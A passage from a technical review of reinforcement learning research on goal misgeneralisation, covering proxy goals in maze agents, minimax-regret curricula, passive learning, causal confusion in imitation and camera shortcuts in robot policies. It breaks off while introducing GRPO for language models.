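Langosco and colleagues did not try any share between 0 and 2%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies that range in theory and in experiments.

They divide levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as in a CoinRun level with the coin at the far end. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a margin C. A level with the coin halfway along is usually distinguishing, because an agent can reach the end without touching the coin. The share of distinguishing levels in training is α.

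Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1, and consider a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. On non-distinguishing levels it does as well as the best policy. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1. Its average shortfall in training is therefore

shortfall ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

This calculation is the core of the paper's Theorem 1. Let ε be the distance from the best average return at which training may stop, and let β be the share of distinguishing levels that the agent meets after training. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and satisfies

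V(π, training) ≥ V(best, training) − ε

V(π, after training) < V(best, after training) − β × C

where V is the average return on the intended goal. The policy is good enough to pass for a success in training, and it does badly afterwards if distinguishing levels become common.

Pursuing the wrong goal may lower an agent's average training reward only slightly. As a hypothetical example, suppose one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, the best policy earns 0.95 on every level, and the proxy policy earns 0.05 on distinguishing levels because it sometimes reaches the target by accident.

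| Levels | Best policy | Proxy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-distinguishing | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distinguishing | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Training average, α = 0.001 | 0.9500 | 0.9491 |
| After training, if all levels are distinguishing | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If returns vary between levels with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average return over a batch of 256 levels has a standard error of 0.0125. This is about 14 times the gap between the two policies, so the gap would not be visible on a learning curve.

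Theorem 1 proves only that training can end with the wrong goal. Policies that pursue the intended goal also lie within ε of the best return, and the theorem can't be used to predict which policy a particular training run will find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used experiments to investigate this.

### How rare is too rare

They built three mazes for a simulated mouse. Each is a 13 × 13 grid in which most squares have a 25% chance of being a wall, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. In ordinary training, which the paper calls domain randomization, the agent practises on new random levels drawn from a fixed mixture of the two kinds.

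| Maze | Usual level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

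In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, picking up every one makes sense. When there are ten keys and three chests, detours for extra keys only delay the reward.

Below these shares, agents scored well on the usual levels but poorly on distinguishing ones. Their scores on the proxy goal rose as their scores on the intended goal fell, so they had not simply got lost.

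We can estimate how many distinguishing levels an agent meets from the total number of levels it trains on. Each round of training uses 256 levels for 128 steps each, so 200 million steps cover about 1.56 million levels.

| Share α | Chance that a batch contains a distinguishing level | Distinguishing levels in 200 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 156,000 |
| 1% | 92% | 15,600 |
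| 0.1% | 23% | 1,560 |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 156 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 16 |

When distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of the training levels, about three batches in four contain no evidence against the proxy goal. At 1%, nearly every batch contains some, but agents in Cheese in the Corner still learned to go to the corner, so a complete lack of distinguishing levels can't explain why they did.

A more likely explanation is the coverage problem from the maze with the coins. A mouse that heads straight for the corner seldom finds cheese elsewhere, so most distinguishing levels give it no reward. It learns to expect little reward in these levels without learning what it should have done. In CoinRun, 2% may have been enough because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident and so gets the reward it needs to learn from.

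### Seven times as much training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether longer training helps. They used Cheese on a Dish, the maze where ordinary training had worked best, and extended the training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million without changing anything else.

At a share of 0.1%, the errors gradually faded after 200 million steps, so these agents were slow to learn, not trapped. At lower shares, further training brought diminishing returns. Even after 1,500 million steps, agents had not matched what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved within 200 million.

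The agents at these lower shares nearly meet the definition of a trapped agent. The procedure stayed the same, the budget was 7.5 times as large, and other agents with the same kind of network had found a better solution.

It is less clear that they would have stayed trapped. When 0.01% of levels are distinguishing, an agent meets about 1,170 of them in 1.5 billion steps, fewer than the 1,560 it meets in 200 million steps when the share is 0.1%. If escape depends mainly on how many such levels the agent has met, its errors at the 0.01% share should start to fade only after about 2 billion steps. The diminishing returns suggest it would take even longer, but the experiment used only three random seeds.

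A longer test would have been feasible. Ordinary training took about 40 minutes for 200 million steps on one graphics processor, so 1,500 million steps would take about five hours and 15 billion about two days. The researchers also did not extend ordinary training in the two harder mazes, where it needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels.

### Training where the agent falls short

Pursuing the proxy goal loses little reward only because levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare, so an obvious remedy is to make those levels common. This is easy if the designer knows the proxy goal in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a method that works without this knowledge. They based it on regret, which they measured separately on each level as the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return.

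Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. The minimax regret objective is instead to minimise the policy's regret on its worst level, as if an opponent always picked the level on which the current policy falls furthest short. In the invented example above, the proxy policy's average shortfall in training was only 0.0009. Against this opponent it would be 0.90, because the opponent would pick a distinguishing level every time.

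By Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible value also satisfies

V(π, after training) ≥ V(best, after training) − ε

for every mixture of the available levels. The proof takes three steps:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle be best on every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.
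3. Its average regret over any mixture of levels is then also at most ε.

Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mixture must be within ε of the minimax-regret solution. If the agent cannot see everything relevant about a level, the smallest possible regret may be above zero, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

The researchers also tried training on the levels with the lowest scores, which failed badly. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels this method stored were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Agents trained this way did poorly even on the usual levels. An unsolvable level has a low score but zero regret, since no policy could do better, so a method that correctly measures regret ignores it.

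#### Replaying and editing levels

No practical method can search all levels for the worst one, so the experiments used two approximations, both of which keep a store of 4,096 levels. Prioritized level replay sometimes draws new levels from the usual mixture, estimates the agent's regret on them and stores those with the highest estimates. At other times it trains the agent on stored levels, favouring those with high regret. ACCEL also copies stored levels with twelve small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the copies on which regret is high.

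In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could only multiply the distinguishing levels it had already found.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers compared two. One used the exact best return, which they could calculate because the mazes are small. The other replaced it with the highest return the agent had achieved on that level, which is available in any environment.

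In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimate learned the intended goal at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. At that lowest share, by the calculation above, it would have drawn about 16 distinguishing levels from the mixture during a run of 200 million training steps. When the researchers allowed edits that move the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even at a share of zero, because the edits created the distinguishing levels that the mixture lacked.

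All methods trained on the same number of steps, but the comparison favours the regret-based ones in one respect because they also played levels just to estimate regret. Their settings imply about three steps of play for each step of training, or 600 million in total. This extra play probably doesn't explain their advantage on Cheese on a Dish, because ordinary training still did worse there at low shares when run for 1,500 million steps.

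For each method and mixture, the researchers tested one trained agent with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Agents trained with better methods and higher shares did well in more positions, but some agents still failed at particular ones.

### Where the remedy fails

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to use the agent's own record to estimate the best return. An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen.

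| | Distinguishing level | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Agent's highest return so far | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Agent's current average | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| True regret | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Estimated regret | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The agent has never done well on the distinguishing level, and with only three chests in the maze, it is unlikely to get a high return by luck. The estimate therefore misses most of the agent's shortfall on that level, and ACCEL stores and copies the usual level instead. Replay suffered less from these errors, probably because it cannot copy the levels it wrongly favours.

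Researchers are working on better estimates. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) agree in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new estimate and a new way to generate levels, which together outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance on unfamiliar levels in general, so it is uncertain how much their method would help against proxy goals.

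*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes an alternative that doesn't use the best return. It favours levels with high "learnability", meaning levels that the agent solves on some attempts but not others. This could work less well once a proxy goal is firmly established. A mouse that always goes to the corner would almost never solve a level with the cheese elsewhere, so such a level would look too hard to be worth practising. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learnability as an approach that nobody had yet tested on this problem.

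The remedy also depends on two assumptions, which the researchers acknowledge. Designers must be able to generate distinguishing levels, at least occasionally, and the reward must be correct on those levels. Both conditions are easy to meet in a simulated maze. In other settings, designers may not think of the situations in which two goals require different behavior, and a reward function that works in ordinary situations may be wrong in unusual ones. Regret-based training would then teach the agent to pursue the faulty reward more consistently.

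### Which of two goals an agent learns

When α is zero, the rewards cannot determine which goal the agent learns, so another factor must. One experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues isolates the effect of how the maze is represented to the agent. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The cheese had one grid, but the researchers gave the dish six identical ones to make it more prominent and the failure clearer.

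With a single grid for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels were distinguishing. Extra copies of that grid made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish, although the mazes and rewards were the same. The regret-based methods did about equally well either way. The 1% threshold for this maze therefore depends partly on how the researchers encoded the dish, and the thresholds for other environments could be much higher or lower.

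#### Colour against shape

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the screen image before the agent sees it made lines invisible about half of the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Among the first 100, which differed only in their random seeds, most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several showed no preference.

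When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. This is probably because computers store images in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on red can see the yellow gem but not the green line, at least against a black background, while one that relies on green can see both.

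To test this, the experimenters offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. Their choices in this test explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line. The channel therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. Some agents seemed to respond to shape as well.

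Since the seed alone could change an agent's preference, a single training run is weak evidence about which goal a procedure produces, and it is even less likely to reveal rare exceptions. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

#### Goals left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) extended this work to agents that learn one goal after another. They first trained 12 agents, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, which made 108 agents including the original 12. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Finally, they put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which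 object the agents reached first.

Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. When each object is given a rating, like a chess player's, the higher-rated object is the one chosen in about 90% of clear preferences in pairs that the researchers had held back.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. But the preference depended on the object: an agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. Black had the least influence of any colour, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

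Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross and then a red diamond can rely on red and largely ignore the diamond shape.

This resembles the primacy bias, but a simpler explanation may be enough. In this set of experiments, the maze contained only the current goal, so the agent lost nothing by still preferring the old one. The second stage therefore had no distinguishing levels for the old and new goals.

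Brown and Young used only one seed for each agent, which the experiments on colour channels show is risky. The large number of agents still makes the general patterns more credible than any single case. The order of training mattered little. A model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it, while a model that ignored the first stage did much worse.

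A popular guess is that agents learn whichever goal is simplest. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues that a simple goal takes fewer of a network's parameters to specify, so more settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to find one of them. The post includes no experiments, and a reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. The dish and colour results suggest that a useful measure of simplicity would have to account for how the agent receives its input, since a dish with six grids is no simpler an idea than a dish with one.

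### Whether a shortcut is a goal

Some researchers would object to saying that these agents have goals, since a CoinRun agent may have learned only a habit of pressing "right" and jumping when something is in the way. To address this objection, Langosco and colleagues proposed testing whether an agent's movements are better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. If the agent scores badly but the pursuit of some reward explains its movements better, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

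The test gave sensible results in a small grid world, classifying movements towards the wrong place as goal-directed and mostly random wandering as not. However, the researchers constructed these movements themselves rather than taking them from trained agents. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in large environments and that it is hard to decide which possible goals to include.

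*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that the difficulty is more fundamental and that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Its example is also a mouse looking for cheese. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. What an observer concludes then depends on which goals they thought to list.

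In CoinRun, the agent was trained with PPO, which, like SAC, trains a critic alongside the policy. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall passable. A policy aiming for the place where the critic's estimates were highest would have stopped at the wall, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 tests in which it reached the wall. "Reach the end of the level" therefore describes both the policy and the critic well on ordinary levels, but the two differ once the wall is passable.

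*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. In about 5,000 test mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the agent had to choose, predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby.

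They also found 11 channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. By changing a single number in one of these channels, they could often send the agent to a location they chose.

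The network represents where the cheese is and uses that information, so the agent is not just following a fixed habit of moving up and to the right. A single goal of reaching the corner also describes the agent poorly, because it usually goes to the cheese.

The theorems do not depend on the answer to this question, because a distinguishing level is one where certain behaviour earns a low return, whatever causes that behaviour. But the mixture matters when someone tests an agent on such levels, because an average success rate of 71% could come from an agent that is unreliable everywhere or from one that does well when the cheese is near but heads for the corner when the cheese is far away.

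## Fixed datasets and faulty rewards

A mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze can still come across cheese elsewhere, because it collects new data as it moves. An agent trained only on a fixed dataset can't do this. Engineers may train a robot on recorded demonstrations, for example, because letting it experiment would be slow or dangerous. Other agents can act freely but receive a faulty reward, so everything they try brings misleading feedback. Neither kind of agent can remove the bias by exploring.

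### An action missing from the record

Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B. Its record holds 1,000 choices of A, each with a reward of 1, and no choices of B. B might be worth 2 or −2. By Bayes' rule,

odds after training = odds before training × P(record if B is worth 2) / P(record if B is worth −2)

The record would be the same in either case, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Repeated passes over the record don't change them either.

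Training still changes a neural network's estimate for B, because the two estimates share weights. In a minimal example, the estimate for A is s + a and the estimate for B is s + b, where s is the shared weight. Training on A's reward raises s and a by equal amounts until they add up to 1, and leaves b at its random starting value.

| Starting value of b | Final estimate for A | Final estimate for B | Choice |
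|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | B |

This table does not include the true value of B. The first network chooses wrongly if B is worth 2, and the second if B is worth −2. If an agent using the second network could act, it would try B, receive the bad reward and correct its estimate, but it can't do this when it has only the recorded data.

### One agent plays and another watches

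In a 1963 experiment, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) sets up a similar comparison between two Double DQN agents.

The active agent played an Atari game for 200 million steps and kept the latest million in its replay buffer. The passive agent had the same kind of network and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never added any experience of its own. The only other difference was their random starting weights. After every million steps, the experimenters tested each agent over 500,000 steps of play.

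Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent, although the same data were good enough for the active agent to learn from. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of recorded situations, on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions.

Those other actions are rare in the record. If an agent acts at random 1% of the time and has 18 actions, it picks any particular one at random about once in 1,800 steps. A buffer of a million steps then holds about 560 random picks of each action, spread over all the situations in the game. A network that slightly overestimates the value of a few rare actions will choose them when it plays, and soon reach situations that the record hardly covers.

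Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part of the set-up at a time, mostly on four games with five seeds.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trained towards targets computed by the active agent's network | It stopped overestimating, but still failed in all but the easiest games |
| It started as an exact copy of the trained active agent, whose policy then stayed fixed | Its score collapsed in all but the easiest games |
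| It started as a copy and learned to predict the returns that the active agent actually obtained | Its predictions were accurate on the recorded data, but its score still collapsed |
| It made more updates on the same data | It did worse |
| The active agent took more random actions | It came closer to the active agent's score |
| It trained only the last layer and shared the others with the active agent | It matched the active agent |
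| 10–20% of its training data came from its own play | The gap shrank substantially |
| Half of its training data came from its own play | The gap disappeared |

Runaway value estimates, covered in the first row, were the leading suspected cause of failure in networks that train too hard on their first data. Here they made the failure worse but were not its main cause. The evidence points to a combination of too little data on some actions and a deep network that fills the gaps with inaccurate estimates.

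The passive agent nearly meets the definition of a trapped agent. It kept its poor policy for 200 million steps, extra updates made it worse, and the active agent had already found a better policy with the same kind of network. These results also fit the fresh-network experiment with the four-legged robot, where the successful new agent kept adding its own experience.

Ostrovski and colleagues go further and conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data. Their experiments mostly used one family of algorithms, which is too narrow a test to establish this. They also point out that other researchers had trained strong Atari agents from fixed records of 200 million steps. In their own tests, a larger buffer helped, but it mostly delayed the failure.

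When an agent can't collect new data, designers usually keep its policy close to the recorded actions or lower its value estimates for actions that the data covers poorly. In the two-action example, the second method would lower B's estimate from 1.1 to below 1, so the agent would choose A. This avoids a loss if B is worth −2, but if B is worth 2, the agent will keep missing the better action unless it gets data about B.

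### Braking because the brake light is on

A fixed dataset can also mislead an agent about why the recorded actions were right. In imitation learning, an agent has no reward and learns to predict what an expert would do in each situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives worse than a model that has to learn from the road because the dashboard is hidden.

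A made-up example shows why a model can learn to rely on the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, in which the expert brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light follows the brake with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. A model that watches for pedestrians and judges 97% of frames correctly scores lower on the recording. But when the first model drives, the light is off at the start, so the model never brakes and the light never comes on.

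de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a hill-climbing task, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games by showing the agent its own previous action. In Pong, agents with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when they played. The same pattern had already appeared in a driving experiment by other researchers, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One model saw the car's recent path and the other did not.

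| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between tests, but the model with less information did better on all three driving measures. The recent path is useful to a human driver, so the problem is probably that it also reveals what the driver was just doing.

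A larger recording of the same kind would not reliably fix this, because the light would still predict braking. Statistical tests on the recording may not help either. In the hill-climbing task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each input revealed about the expert's action once the previous situation and action were known. The two inputs that mattered scored 0.013 and 0.019 bits, while the irrelevant one scored higher, at 0.027 bits.

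Their remedy uses a small amount of interaction:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it learns a policy for every subset.
2. Run some of these policies in the environment and record each one's total reward.
3. Estimate from these rewards which inputs help and which do harm.
4. Keep the policy that uses only the helpful inputs.

In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, the new method needed only tens of episodes to make the agent perform nearly as well as one that had never seen the misleading input. A standard imitation method that learns by interacting needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in the hopping task. The new method also worked in Pong and one other Atari game, and helped in the third. However, the experimenters had added the misleading input themselves in all five tasks, and they did not test the method on realistic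 driving.

If designers already know which input misleads the agent, they may not need any interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method for a common case, where the agent learns to repeat the expert's previous action. The method trains on recordings alone, but designers must already know that the previous action is the problem.

### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

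Many recent robots learn by imitation from large collections of demonstrations. Their policies, called vision-language-action models, turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. In simulation, when told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

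Open X-Embodiment combines many smaller datasets that different laboratories recorded, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appear in more than one of these datasets. A model can therefore often identify the task from the background or camera angle, without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues derive a measure of this problem for two equally large datasets with no tasks or camera angles in common:

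association between camera angle and task = 4 / (C + 4)

An association of 1 means the task can be identified exactly from the angle, and 0 means the angle gives no information about the task. C is the variety of tasks and angles within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the association is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, in every combination, C is 8 and the association falls to a third. More variety of this kind would reduce the association further, but removing it completely requires overlap between the datasets, because otherwise the angle always identifies which dataset an episode came from.

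An experiment with a real robot arm supports this. The researchers took π0, a model already trained on large robot datasets, and trained it further on 20 demonstrations of one task from the left camera and 20 of another from the right. They then swapped the cameras. In a second version, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. In a third version, they used software to generate the missing views of the original demonstrations.

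| Training data | Shortcut score (0 to 1) | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed from both sides | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

Human raters assigned the shortcut scores after watching videos of the attempts. With only ten attempts per condition, the figures are uncertain, but the improvement from the third object is large. The demonstrations with that object helped by breaking the general link between camera and task, even though they never showed either original task from the other camera.

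More varied data can also make the problem worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. The tested model's success rate on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero. Tasks and angles need to vary independently.

None of these experiments tested much longer training, but there is little reason to expect it to help. On the training data, a robot that follows the camera makes the same movements as one that follows the instruction, so nothing in the data would correct it. The same problem affects an agent with a proxy goal if it never meets a level that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal.

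Ordinary tests can miss that a robot model is identifying its task from the camera image and ignoring its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that trained without any instructions and still succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image was nearly always enough to identify the task.

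#### Why some models resist the shortcut

Whether a model takes the shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the camera-angle test in simulation with more models. SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never took the shortcut, while the much larger π0 and its successor π0.5 did. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that interprets images and text generally made it perform worse, even when the replacement scored higher on general tests.

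They also propose a remedy that needs no new data. During training, a second network learns to predict the task from the model's internal representation of the image, while the model learns to make that prediction harder. The instructions then become the more reliable guide to the task. This method often eliminated the shortcut in several simulated and real settings.

A model may even locate an object correctly and still reach for the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then tested six models. Five closed their grippers almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object's new position in only 42 of 200 attempts, even though the part of its network that processes the object's name was attending to the right place.

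The researchers then blocked two routes inside π0.5. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model made 29 successful reaches. Blocking the route that connects the instruction to the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the arm movements raised it to 64. The direct route had apparently stored where each object used to be. Blocking it did almost no harm in the original scenes, where the model made 199 successful reaches out of 200. Strengthening the first route and suppressing the direct one while the robot was acting raised its success rate on a set of moved-object tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining.

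### Settling on the wrong point

When the feedback itself is wrong, an agent can collect as much data as it likes and still learn the wrong behaviour. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, use a minimal model to prove that training can settle down normally at a wrong answer. Each update changes a parameter θ by

−η × (∇L(θ) + b)

where η is the learning rate, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the true objective L, and b is a constant error in the training signal. If L is shaped like a smooth bowl and η is small enough, θ converges to the point where ∇L(θ) = −b. The true optimum is where ∇L(θ) = 0, so the two points differ whenever b is not zero.

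For example, let L = ½(θ − 10)², with b = 2 and η = 0.1. The true optimum is θ = 10, but training converges to θ = 8.

| Updates | θ | Size of next update | Distance from true optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.21 | 0.28 | 4.79 |
| 50 | 7.96 | 0.004 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 8.00 | 0.00002 | 2.00 |

The shrinking updates look like success, and for a long time θ does get closer to 10, but further training only brings it closer to 8. The proof shows that this can happen, but a deep network's objective is not a simple bowl, so we can't use the proof to predict what a particular agent will do.

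#### A hopping robot with a distorted signal

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it with PPO on the correct reward for 1 million steps, then distorted the training signal for up to another million. They used five seeds and measured performance with the correct reward throughout.

One version of the experiment subtracted 1 from every reward. In runs that ended at 1.75 million steps, the average true return fell by about 30%, from 3,193 to 2,250. In runs of other lengths, it fell by 36% to 42%, with no steady trend.

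A constant shift in reward would be harmless if every episode lasted equally long, but a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, subtracting 1 per step lowers the discounted return by about 39 if the robot falls after 50 steps and by about 99 if it keeps going for 500. The shift also exactly cancels the standard reward's bonus of 1 for each step the robot stays upright. The agents were probably adapting to a task in which staying upright had become less valuable.

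The other version distorted the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. With probability p, the experimenters reversed its sign, so the agent learned to avoid a good action or repeat a bad one. On average, this multiplies the advantage by 1 − 2p.

| p | Average signal, compared with the correct one | Return after 0.25 million distorted steps | After 0.5 million | After 1 million |
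|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 2,868 | 3,191 | 2,496 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1,493 | 1,388 | 494 |
| 0.7 | −40% | 336 | 151 | 49 |

At p = 0.3, the signal is weaker but still points the right way on average, and the robot kept most of its skill. At p = 0.5, the signal is pure noise. At p = 0.7, it trains the robot to do worse, and the robot got worse the longer it trained.

These runs are weaker evidence than the title *Stable but Wrong* suggests. The researchers checked that the policy was still changing and that training had not broken down numerically, but they acknowledge that active updates don't prove convergence. A return that is still falling towards zero may not have settled. They also compared each agent with its own performance at the end of clean training, instead of with agents that continued on the correct reward. PPO can deteriorate without any distortion, as the simulated ant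 did, so part of the 30–42% drop could have another cause. The collapse at p = 0.7 is probably too fast and too large to have happened without the distortion.

#### Correcting an error with the right evidence

Zhang and colleagues tested corrections in two systems other than the hopping robot. The first searched a five-dimensional space for the best location, choosing its own measurements as it went. Region A was broad and easy to find, with an average value of 0.67, while region B was narrow and remote but slightly better, with an average of 0.73. After 332 measurements, the system ranked A above B in all 19 runs they analysed.

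| Added measurements | Runs corrected by random measurements | Runs corrected by measurements near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

In a matched set of runs where A really was better, measurements near B never reversed the correct ranking, so they did not simply push the system towards B.

The second system was an image classifier that had learned to associate a small square mark with cars, because every car in its later training images carried one. Adding the mark to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its answers. The researchers then trained it further on 50 images, about half of which were correctly labeled pictures of other objects with the mark added. The figure fell to about 10%. Training on the same images without the marks reduced it only to about 25%.

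Both experiments support using targeted evidence over more data in general, but the researchers had specified the errors in advance. They knew that B was better and where to find it, and they had added the mark themselves. They also chose the 19 runs partly because the system had ranked the regions wrongly. The results are therefore of little help in finding an error that nobody suspects.

Targeted evidence also helps only if it is correct. The search system had measured too little near B, and each new measurement there was accurate. If the reward itself is wrong, new experience contains the same error wherever the agent collects it, so someone has to correct the reward. That correction is enough in the minimal model, where, with b set to 0, θ moves from 8 towards 10 and covers 90% of the distance in 22 updates. A deep network might recover more slowly or not at all, because early training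 can damage it in ways that good data don't quickly undo. The Hopper runs don't show whether this happens, because they all ended with the distortion still in place.

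## Language models that stop exploring during reinforcement learning

The hopping robot got worse because the experimenters distorted its reward. Developers of language models try to avoid faulty rewards by training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding problems. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

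Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text during pretraining. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It starts out knowing far more than an untrained game-playing agent, but it still produces its own training data during reinforcement learning, so it can have the same coverage problem as the agent in the maze with the coins.

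### Sixteen attempts at one problem

The most common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each problem, it does the following:

1. Sample a group of answers from the model, often 8 or 16.
2. Score each answer.
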